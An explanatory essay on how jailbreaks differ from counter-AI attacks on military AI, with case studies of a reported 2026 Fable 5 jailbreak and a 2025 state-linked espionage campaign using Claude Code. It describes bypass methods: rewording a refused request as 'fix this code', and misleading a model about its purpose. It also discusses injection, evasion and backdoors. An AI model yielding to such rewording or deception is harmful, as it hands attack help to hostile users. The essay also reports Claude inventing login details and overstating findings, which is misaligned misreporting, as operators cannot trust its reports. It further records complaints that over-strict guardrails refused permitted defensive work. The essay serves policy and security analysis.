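# Jailbreaks and attacks on an adversary's deployed AI systems: two threats and the research that bears on each

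## Two ways to attack an AI system: obtaining forbidden help and causing failure

People attack artificial intelligence (AI) systems with two different aims. Some want the system to give help that its developer meant it to refuse, such as malware or instructions for a weapon. Researchers call an input that gets such help a jailbreak. Other attackers want the system to fail the people who rely on it, typically a rival's soldiers or intelligence analysts. Defence writers call this counter-AI. The difference bears on whether published jailbreak research helps a hostile state defeat military AI, and so on whether governments should restrict that research.

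### A chatbot and a drone

Suppose someone asks a commercial chatbot for malware and the chatbot refuses. The user rewrites the request as a scene in a novel, tells the model to play a character who never says no, and gets the code. The attacker is an ordinary customer, the company that runs the chatbot owns the system, and the people harmed are third parties who receive the malware. The chatbot still works as well as before for other customers. The attacker also needs it to work well, because jailbreaking a model that writes bad code is useless. Harm that people do to third parties with help from a working AI system is called misuse.

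Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that China's People's Liberation Army trains troops to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, so that an opponent's AI misidentifies them. If a rival's drone flies over a column of such vehicles, its software may find nothing of interest. The attacker in this case is the army on the ground, which does not own the drone, has no account with its software and may never have sent it a query. The rival owns the system and is also the party harmed, because its commanders now act on false information. The system has failed when its owner needed it, possibly without anyone noticing.

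The chatbot's attacker benefits from a more capable model, so a developer who makes the model better at writing code also makes it more useful to jailbreak. The army wants its adversary's system to make mistakes, so better vehicle recognition only makes that system harder to attack.

### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the field's reference taxonomy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, issued it in March 2025 as AI 100-2e2025.

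The army that disguises its vehicles against a recognition model is mounting an evasion attack, which alters a trained model's input to cause an error without changing the model. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and they usually find it by calculating which changes push the model towards a wrong answer. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern computed to cause such an error.

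Other attacks happen earlier, while the developer is still building the model. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a model during training and later activates with a chosen trigger. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a square of white pixels that makes an image model return whatever label the attacker picked.

Language models gave attackers another route, because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in a document, web page or tool output that a model will read while working for someone else. Many language models now run as agents, which take actions such as browsing the web or running commands to pursue a user's goal. If the planted text makes an agent carry out the attacker's task instead of its user's, the attack is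 called agent hijacking. A military target might be a decision-support system, which gathers and analyses data for commanders or analysts and leaves the decision to them. A foresight study by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on how adversaries might counter NATO's military AI covered these systems as well as autonomous platforms.

Attackers also differ in what they know. With white-box access, an attacker has full knowledge of the model's design and parameters. With black-box access, the attacker has no such knowledge and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box cases fall in between, for instance when an attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system would fare against the worst possible opponent, while black-box attacks are the practical ones. The chatbot user has black-box access, with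 an account and plenty of attempts. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. A customer of a cloud service can easily send that many, but an army facing a rival's drone may not be able to send even one.

The army can instead practise on a different model. An attack transfers when it is computed on one model and also succeeds against another. The attacker trains a substitute model or takes a freely available one, computes an attack on it with white-box access, and then tries that attack on the real target. Several research groups explain transfer by noting that models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between categories. How well an attack transfers depends partly on how vulnerable the target itself is and how complex the substitute is. Transfer is the mechanism by which work on a public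 model could in principle hurt a secret one.

### Where NIST puts the two threats

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks first by the kind of AI system and then by the attacker's objective. It lists three objectives for attacks on predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts and includes vehicle detectors. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. A privacy compromise extracts restricted information about the training data or the model. The third objective, an integrity violation, fits the drone. Vassilev and colleagues define it as "an AI system being forced to misperform against its intended objectives" while producing outputs that serve the attacker's objectives.

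Attackers of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, have the same three objectives and one more, misuse enablement. The glossary defines this as a "circumvention of technical restrictions imposed by the AI system's owner on its use". These restrictions typically keep the model from producing output that could hurt others, and they include the standing instructions that a developer puts in front of every conversation and training that teaches a model to refuse.

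Jailbreaks became a separate category because developers of general-purpose models added technical barriers to stop their systems from doing harmful things on request, and people then began attacking those barriers. A vehicle detector has no such barriers to attack, because it only labels images and never refuses a request.

The chatbot user therefore falls under misuse enablement, and the disguised column falls under integrity violation. Singer and Graham also describe Chinese training in swamping battlefield computers with noise, which looks more like an attack on availability.

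The two categories are meant to be distinct, but their definitions overlap. Read literally, the definition of an integrity violation also covers a jailbreak, since the company intends its chatbot to refuse and the attacker gets it to produce the output he wants. The explanation that accompanies the definition for generative AI distinguishes the two more clearly. Vassilev and colleagues write that in an integrity violation, attackers can "weaponize the trust" that users place in a system. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot doesn't exploit anyone's trust in its answers, because the only person who reads the answer is the one who asked for it.

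### Why people confuse them

The word "adversary" is one source of confusion. Machine-learning researchers use it for anyone who tries to make a model behave in a way its builders did not intend, including a student or a colleague, while defence officials use it for countries such as China or Russia. The phrase "adversarial attack on a language model" can therefore sound like an act of war even when it accurately describes a student's jailbreak.

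One technique can also serve several goals, so the index of NIST's taxonomy lists some techniques under several objectives. The table shows the main entries for generative AI, plus evasion of predictive systems for comparison.

| Technique | Availability breakdown | Integrity violation | Privacy compromise | Misuse enablement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection by the user (the entry that includes jailbreaks) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
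| Indirect prompt injection | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Data poisoning | yes | yes | no | no |
| Backdoor poisoning | no | yes | yes | no |
| Evasion (predictive AI) | no | yes | no | no such objective |

Prompts typed by the user appear in every column. The same wording trick might get a recipe for a poison, reveal a company's confidential instructions to its chatbot, or make an agent run the attacker's commands on a company database. NIST counts only the first of these as misuse. The index also has a gap. In the taxonomy's text, Vassilev and colleagues describe an attacker who poisons training data so that a secret phrase later works as a universal jailbreak, but the misuse column has no entry for backdoors used this way.

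The taxonomy even lists a jailbreak among the evasion attacks, in its part on predictive AI, under adversarial examples in text. The user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of typed characters, and the chatbot gives harmful information that it would have refused to give had the word been typed plainly. The placement makes some sense, because the input is disguised so that a trained model misreads it, as with a painted vehicle. But the attacker uses the disguise to obtain forbidden help.

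In *Securing AI Systems*, written for people who defend systems, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) of the Japan AI Safety Institute argue that such overlaps make NIST's taxonomy hard for practitioners to use. They complain that many methods recur across its categories, which makes the descriptions repetitive. Model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself, has three separate identifiers, and the entries for indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs" describe identical attacks in terms of different objectives.

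Kiribuchi and colleagues instead sort attacks by technique alone, ignoring the attacker's objective, which gives eleven types. One is evasion, and another is prompt injection, which covers six of NIST's entries. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, lists jailbreaks and prompt injection separately, but Kiribuchi and colleagues match both to their prompt injection type. This may well be more convenient for a security team, since the countermeasures depend on the technique. But it is less useful than sorting by objective for working out who gains from a published attack, because it puts the customer who wants a forbidden recipe in the same class as the saboteur who plants instructions in somebody else's documents.

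### What "counter-AI" means

The term "counter-AI" entered American legislation through Senator Mark Warner. A May 2024 press release presented a bill by Warner and Senator Thom Tillis that would create an Artificial Intelligence Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop guidance against "counter-AI techniques" (Office of Senator Warner, 2024). The bill's text listed ways to exploit weaknesses in AI systems: data poisoning, evasion attacks, privacy-based attacks and "abuse attacks".

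Congress created the centre in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Section 6504 of that act, *Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center*, defines counter-artificial intelligence as techniques for extracting information about an AI system's behaviour, or for learning how to manipulate it, "in order to subvert the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of that system or an adjacent one. The definition does not mention rival states or battlefields. It covers a jailbreak if getting round a refusal counts as subverting a chatbot's integrity. It also covers learning how to manipulate a system, but only when the purpose is subversion, which should exclude researchers who look for flaws so that they can be fixed. The term's military sense comes from its context, since Congress told the centre to promote secure adoption of AI among arms suppliers and managers of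 national security systems.

In July 2026 Warner introduced a new bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. It repeats the 2025 definition word for word under a new name, "adversarial-artificial intelligence", but changes the list of weaknesses. The new list drops "abuse attacks", keeps data poisoning and evasion, and adds attacks "designed to circumvent or degrade the safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms" of an AI system. Jailbreaks are the clearest example of these. If the bill became law, fooling a drone and getting malware from a chatbot would both exploit what the law calls an "artificial intelligence security vulnerability".

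Warner's draft separates the two threats in one place. It would have the NSA centre advise developers on security threats to their models, or on the ability of foreign actors to use those models for hacking, weapons design or surveillance. The same office would handle both.

Military authors use "counter-AI" more narrowly, for an action meant to make an AI system that an adversary relies on misperceive, misbehave or fail, though some include defence against such actions. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes counter-AI as the effort to undermine, deceive or protect AI systems. Its offensive forms include adversarial examples, poisoned data, copying a model through repeated queries, and floods of synthetic data. The Modern War Institute at West Point applies four classes of attack to an imaginary system for identifying enemy armoured vehicles: poisoning, evasion,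 reverse engineering and inference. Neither list includes jailbreaks. *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion piece in C4ISRNET, proposes a US doctrine of AI countermeasures with four approaches, one of which is to pollute large language models.

People who write about AI security in general more often group the two threats together. The clearest example is a 2025 article in The Cipher Brief by a former leader of digital transformation at the CIA. Under the single heading of counter-AI, it describes a reconnaissance drone that mistakes specially marked military vehicles for civilian infrastructure, a bank whose lending data an insider has poisoned, and innocuous-looking prompts that get a language model to produce malware code or instructions for crimes. The author doesn't mention that in the last case the model performs well, but for someone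 it shouldn't help.

Institutions also group the two threats together, for administrative reasons. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) puts harmful outputs, tampering with models and data, and prompt injection in a single scheme, which makes sense for a vendor whose customers face all of them. The skills description in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes both protecting AI against cyberattack and reducing the threat from AI whose users have malicious intent. The NSA describes its centre's subject as keeping systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which covers both a chatbot that writes malware and a drone that overlooks a tank.

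Writing for policy makers can keep the two threats separate, as Rescorla (2026) does in the summary of *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. He writes that attackers can construct inputs that make a system produce the results they choose, and in the next sentence that they can also use AI directly to generate dangerous content.

### The argument from published jailbreaks to military failure

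One argument for government restrictions on publishing jailbreaks links the two threats. Armed forces are using general-purpose models, or close relatives of them, in logistics, analysis and command support. A paper on jailbreaks describes a weakness in such a model and the method for finding more. Attacks transfer between models, and a rival's engineers read English and have the same access to the literature as everyone else. On this view, a rival can therefore learn from published jailbreaks how to manipulate military AI.

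NIST's taxonomy supports several of the premises behind the worry about jailbreak papers. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a weakness in one widely used model can affect many applications built on it. They observe that many techniques for attacking a model through its prompts work for several attacker objectives. They also report that researchers have used openly released models to compute strings of text that then worked on closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a paid interface.

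The weak point is the inference that a method for getting forbidden answers from a model would also make a military system fail. A vehicle detector, for example, has no refusals to bypass. Jailbreaks and evasion share some mathematics, but jailbreak research mostly borrowed from evasion research. Researchers were using altered inputs to fool spam filters by 2004 and image-recognition networks by 2013, and later researchers adapted methods from that work to compute jailbreaks. A rival who wants to hide tanks can read the evasion literature directly, and it would remain available if jailbreak papers were banned.

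The argument is stronger for language models in military service, where the main question is who can write the input. NIST's taxonomy defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user. A Chinese officer attacking an American decision-support system would not be its user, so he would have to plant text where the system will read it. He would also want a wrong summary or a wrong action rather than a forbidden answer. Wording that makes a model disregard its developer's rules might still do so from inside a planted document, but this has to be tested and cannot be inferred from a list of techniques that the two kinds of attack share.

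It is also uncertain how much real attackers depend on research papers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without computing the changes. A state with a research budget may behave differently from these fraudsters, so the finding only weakens the presumption that attackers work from the literature.

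None of the works named here makes the argument outright. Captain Scott Pleasants, a US Army Reserve officer, comes closest in *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He warns of an adversary "who has read the same academic literature we have" and is applying it to American defence AI. The literature he has in mind covers poisoned training data, deceptive inputs, manipulated computing clusters and the theft of models through queries. He does not include jailbreaks among his attack classes. His main precedent is an analogy from systems without AI: Sandworm, the Russian military hacking unit that cut power in Ukraine by misusing the grid's control software. He cites no Chinese incident and judges only that such research in China is "plausibly underway".

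Neither Pleasants nor the former CIA official concludes that researchers should publish less. The article in The Cipher Brief, which lumps the two threats together more than any other, ends with a call to increase funding for counter-AI research. Pleasants asks for adversarial testing before deployment and for proof of where training data and models came from. His complaint about the open literature is that defenders don't use it. It contains methods for detecting tampered models and inputs, but he finds that operational systems rarely have them in place.

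## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, a commercial AI model made by the American company Anthropic, on national-security grounds after hearing that researchers had jailbroken it. Customers lost access for more than two weeks. Officials cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the model. The case seems at first to connect a jailbreak with military danger, as the argument for restricting research requires.

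### The release and Amazon's report

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. For Fable 5, which it released to the general public, Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block replies when a user asks for potentially harmful hacking help.

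Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in Fortune that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, were stress-testing Fable 5 that week and found a way past its safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June and shared a report on the bypass. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times beforehand and received no objection.

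It is disputed how much the calls mattered. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. At a House hearing in July, he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

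### The directive and its withdrawal

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The government kept the letter confidential, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries Bloomberg's report. Lutnick told the company to apply for an individual licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model. The requirement covered every destination and every "foreign person", wherever located, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for violating it.

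The order also covered deemed exports. Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore barred Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States as well as a customer in Canada. American citizens could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, puts the company's deadline at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

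Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. The department had evaluated "diversion risks", according to the letter as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. The export controls on Fable 5 remained until a third letter, dated 30 June, stated that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

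By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

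### What the researchers asked for

The fullest public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic gave her a copy and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic, in an interview excerpted by Willison (2026), that the company was not paying her.

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* reports that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus, an older Anthropic model, to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code". This worked, and the researchers took several more manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing whether the repairs held.

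Anthropic gives a slightly different account, saying that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case produced code demonstrating how to exploit one. The two accounts may well describe the same output. Programmers usually check a patch by trying the attack on the patched program and confirming that it fails, so a script that tests a patch can also be a small demonstration of the attack.

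### Whether it was a jailbreak

In its first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of hacking help with a single method. Anthropic said that outside testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that if a finding like this justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

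Moussouris wrote on X that the reported jailbreak was "not a jailbreak" but "Defense Oriented Prompting", and said that defenders need the capability (quoted in Ma, 2026, *It's not a jailbreak*). Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that asking a model to read a codebase and identify its flaws "is a code review", which security teams use AI for every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

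Amazon's researchers did find a jailbreak in the usual sense. Anthropic had intended Fable 5 to refuse to look for security flaws, and it did refuse until the researchers reworded their request. Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these over-blocked requests a safety margin and says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The rewording got Fable 5 to answer requests within this margin but, according to Anthropic, none beyond it.

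Moussouris objects to the refusal itself. People who defend software find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she argued that no developer could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. According to Fortune's summary of her position in *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026), the jailbreak was easy, but Fable's value to defenders outweighs the risk of attackers using the technique.

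The new classifier partly supports Moussouris's position. Anthropic could block the technique after all, but it concedes that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. After the models came back, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

### The same help from other models

Even if the finding was a jailbreak, it may have given an attacker nothing new. Anthropic gave other models the tests in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

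These results come from a company that wanted to put its product back on sale. But CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the signatories of the open letter, who use such models for their work, also said other models could reproduce the findings. They accepted that models of the Mythos class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but denied that they are "uniquely good". If a Chinese intelligence officer can get the same answer from Kimi, cutting off his access to Fable does little to stop him. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to one model and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

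The objection is strong against what the report demonstrated, but weaker against what other people might have done with the technique. Amazon's researchers worked on flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, so their success doesn't show much about whether the same wording would have got Fable 5 to find serious unknown flaws, where a more capable model would matter most. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

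Others described the finding in more alarming terms. Axios' sources said Amazon had reached portions of the Mythos model that pose a national-security threat. Summarising public reporting, the law firm Mayer Brown writes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the method opened up unrestricted abilities such as discovering unknown vulnerabilities and generating working exploits. Moussouris had read the report and believed she was the only outside expert who had. Her account favours Anthropic, but Anthropic chose to show her the report.

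### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule that lets BIS require a licence when it judges that an item is too likely to end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters article based on a copy of the letter, that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

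There is a reasonable case for this fear, however serious the bugs in Amazon's report were. Only safeguards separated the public model from one that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and researchers had got past them within days. The administration reportedly concluded that if researchers in the United States could do this, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic had also said publicly that universal jailbreaks would probably be found eventually. An official who waits for proof of a serious jailbreak may not get it until someone uses one in an attack. Mayer Brown, which criticizes much else in the order, accepts that the concern about foreign military intelligence had "a factual basis in public record", given the models' reported offensive capabilities.

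Officials also had doubts about the company. According to the White House, they had learned a few weeks earlier that Anthropic had made an earlier Mythos model available to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and they threatened export controls at the time. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said that Anthropic at first dismissed Amazon's report as "not a real issue". A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue, and said that it had revoked the foreign entity's access without needing a threat. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the controls on how the company had reacted.

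The government did not show how these concerns led to a worldwide ban. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The letter also applied a rule written for a defined set of countries to all foreigners. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required. For the technical assessment, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that researchers from the center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is reporting their view accurately, it is hard to reconcile with the order.

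Senator Mark Warner, whose AI security bills would expand the government's role, told CyberScoop that some export restrictions on frontier models may be warranted. He wanted clear rules and consistent standards, and he questioned whether objective security concerns had driven the controls on Fable 5. Earlier in 2026, the administration had put Anthropic on a national-security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

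### Misuse by a foreign intelligence service

Officials feared hacking, and during the negotiations the government wanted assurances that the models "cannot be used to harm the U.S.", in Reuters' words. A foreign intelligence officer could get past Fable 5's refusals, have it find flaws in software that Americans use, and break into their systems. Such an attack would be misuse, since the officer is a user of the model and wants Fable 5 because it is good at finding flaws.

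In the letter, "military" describes the customer the government feared. Neither Lutnick, in the quoted parts of his three letters, nor Kessler, in his reported testimony, claimed that the finding would help a rival disable or deceive an AI system used by the American armed forces. The obvious subject for such a claim would have been the National Security Agency's use of Mythos. Krell told ClearanceJobs that the agency had kept using the model, under an exemption from the government's ban on Anthropic, because nothing else matched it for discovering vulnerabilities. An official worried about counter-AI would have wanted to know whether an outsider could make the agency's model overlook a flaw or report one that didn't exist. Amazon's technique has no evident bearing on that, because it only gets the model to help the person typing.

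A hostile service could still use a jailbroken Fable 5 to find a flaw in the software around a military AI system and break in through it. The military system would then be an ordinary hacking target, like a bank or a power company.

The order in which the models returned also fits a fear of misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet it returned first, because Commerce could name the organisations that would use it. Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account and returned only after Anthropic strengthened its refusals.

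Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so that governments have an agreed standard for when to act. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. All four criteria measure help to an attacker, not whether the model would fail someone who relies on it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on taking the user beyond existing tools. It would now score high on how easily others can obtain it, since its central prompt is three words long and has appeared in a Fortune headline.

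### Access restricted, publication left alone

The controls restricted access to the models, which was legally novel because someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's parameters or code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, Mayer Brown notes, and a bill to give it authority over remote access was still pending in Congress. The essay in the Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce could point to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on many answers from an existing one, and argue that access amounts to a slow release of the technology. The essay finds this argument weak because existing rules don't count potential access alone as a release. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded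 the government's legal authority.

The order did not restrict what anyone could say about the jailbreak, and US export rules largely exclude openly published research. Anthropic outlined the technique on the day it received the letter, and Moussouris published the prompts' wording while the controls were still in force. On 30 June Anthropic invited more findings through a programme on HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report security flaws.

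Cutting off access makes sense against misuse. Someone who knows that "fix this code" gets past Fable 5's refusal cannot use the trick without access to Fable 5, and access can resume once the developer has blocked the trick, even if the description is still circulating. The same measure would achieve much less against counter-AI, because an army that paints its vehicles to fool a drone does not need an account that the developer could suspend. Barring foreigners from Fable 5 would at most have stopped them practising on that model. They would still have had the published method and every other model to practise on.

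The controls were still a crude way to prevent misuse. They shut out allied governments and companies, and in practice they also took the models away from American defenders. Moussouris compares them with a mistake made in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of arms and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it covered disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, and she spent years on the American expert group that helped win exemptions for defensive work. Unlike Lutnick's order, the 2013 controls covered researchers sharing findings with each other.

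The order may still discourage people from reporting what they find. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less willing to discuss potential vulnerabilities with the government, according to Ma. Anthropic had been open with officials about what its models could do, and Murphy thought this had backfired.

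## The state-linked hackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025

When American officials restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they feared that a foreign intelligence service would use it for hacking. Anthropic had already reported a case of this kind in November 2025. Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's commercial programming agent.

### The campaign

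According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and labelled the group GTG-1002. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and did not name the victims.

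The hackers ran several instances of Claude Code at once and connected them to ordinary open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. After a person entered a target, Claude mapped the organisation's systems, found vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

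Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, a figure it inferred from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. People chose the targets, approved each move from reconnaissance to attack, and decided what data to take. In a shorter web version of the report, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. That version first said Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

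Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the hackers got around this by misleading the model about who they were and what the work was for, which the company calls jailbreaking.

Claude's errors slowed the hackers down. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, reporting login details that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

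The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, its investigators mapped the operation, closed accounts as they identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the hackers had already stolen data, and Anthropic found signs that they had given other teams access to the breached networks, which closing Claude accounts would not end.

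### Doubts about the evidence

Some security researchers were immediately sceptical of the report. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some called it "made up" and others accused Anthropic of overstating the incident. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, criticised the report's lack of transparency and said it described things hackers could already do. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that experts thought Anthropic had probably played down the human role. One of them, Dan Tentler, doubted that attackers could get results from these models that other people cannot.

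A consultant quoted by The Stack complained that Anthropic "didn't give defenders a single IOC" (indicator of compromise). An IOC is a technical trace, such as an internet address or a file, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Semafor discussed such disclosures as a form of marketing and also noted complaints that the report was vague.

Anthropic's own account supports part of Beaumont's criticism. The hackers used standard tools, and their custom work went into connecting them. The autonomy figure is also easy to misread. It measures only tactical work, so a campaign could score 90% even if people made every important decision.

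The missing indicators are a more serious problem, because without them outsiders cannot check the number of victims, Claude's share of the work or the link to China. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group but did not give its evidence. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking. The 2025 report stressed that the group was well resourced and coordinated, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. The later report calls the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored", though this may just be Anthropic's usual phrase for such groups.

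The research firm Forrester defended the company in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, arguing that critics were holding an AI developer to the standards of the world's top security vendors and that disclosures like this one put pressure on other developers to publish too. This is a fair point about the report's format, but the evidence is still missing.

Later reporting makes the claimed autonomy more plausible. Anthropic says that every class of attacker it investigated in 2026 had adopted the same way of working, and that publicly available software provides much of what it requires. Its 2026 report includes indicators for many cases, and Microsoft separately described a method that one of the groups used. Anthropic is still the main source for the claims about GTG-1002.

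### A hostile state and a working model

Whether an attacker is a rival state and whether the attack degrades a rival's AI are separate questions, though people easily merge them. In the case of GTG-1002, the attacker was probably a rival state, but the attack did not degrade a rival's AI. Claude mostly worked as the hackers wished, and the victims were third parties whose networks they entered, so this was misuse. It would still have been misuse if the hackers had been ordinary criminals or had done half of the work by hand, so the disputes over attribution and autonomy do not affect the classification.

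The state-linked hackers misled Claude, an American AI system, about what it was doing, but only they relied on its answers in those sessions. When Claude failed by inventing login details, the hackers lost time. Defenders can try to cause such failures on purpose by planting text where a hostile AI agent will read it.

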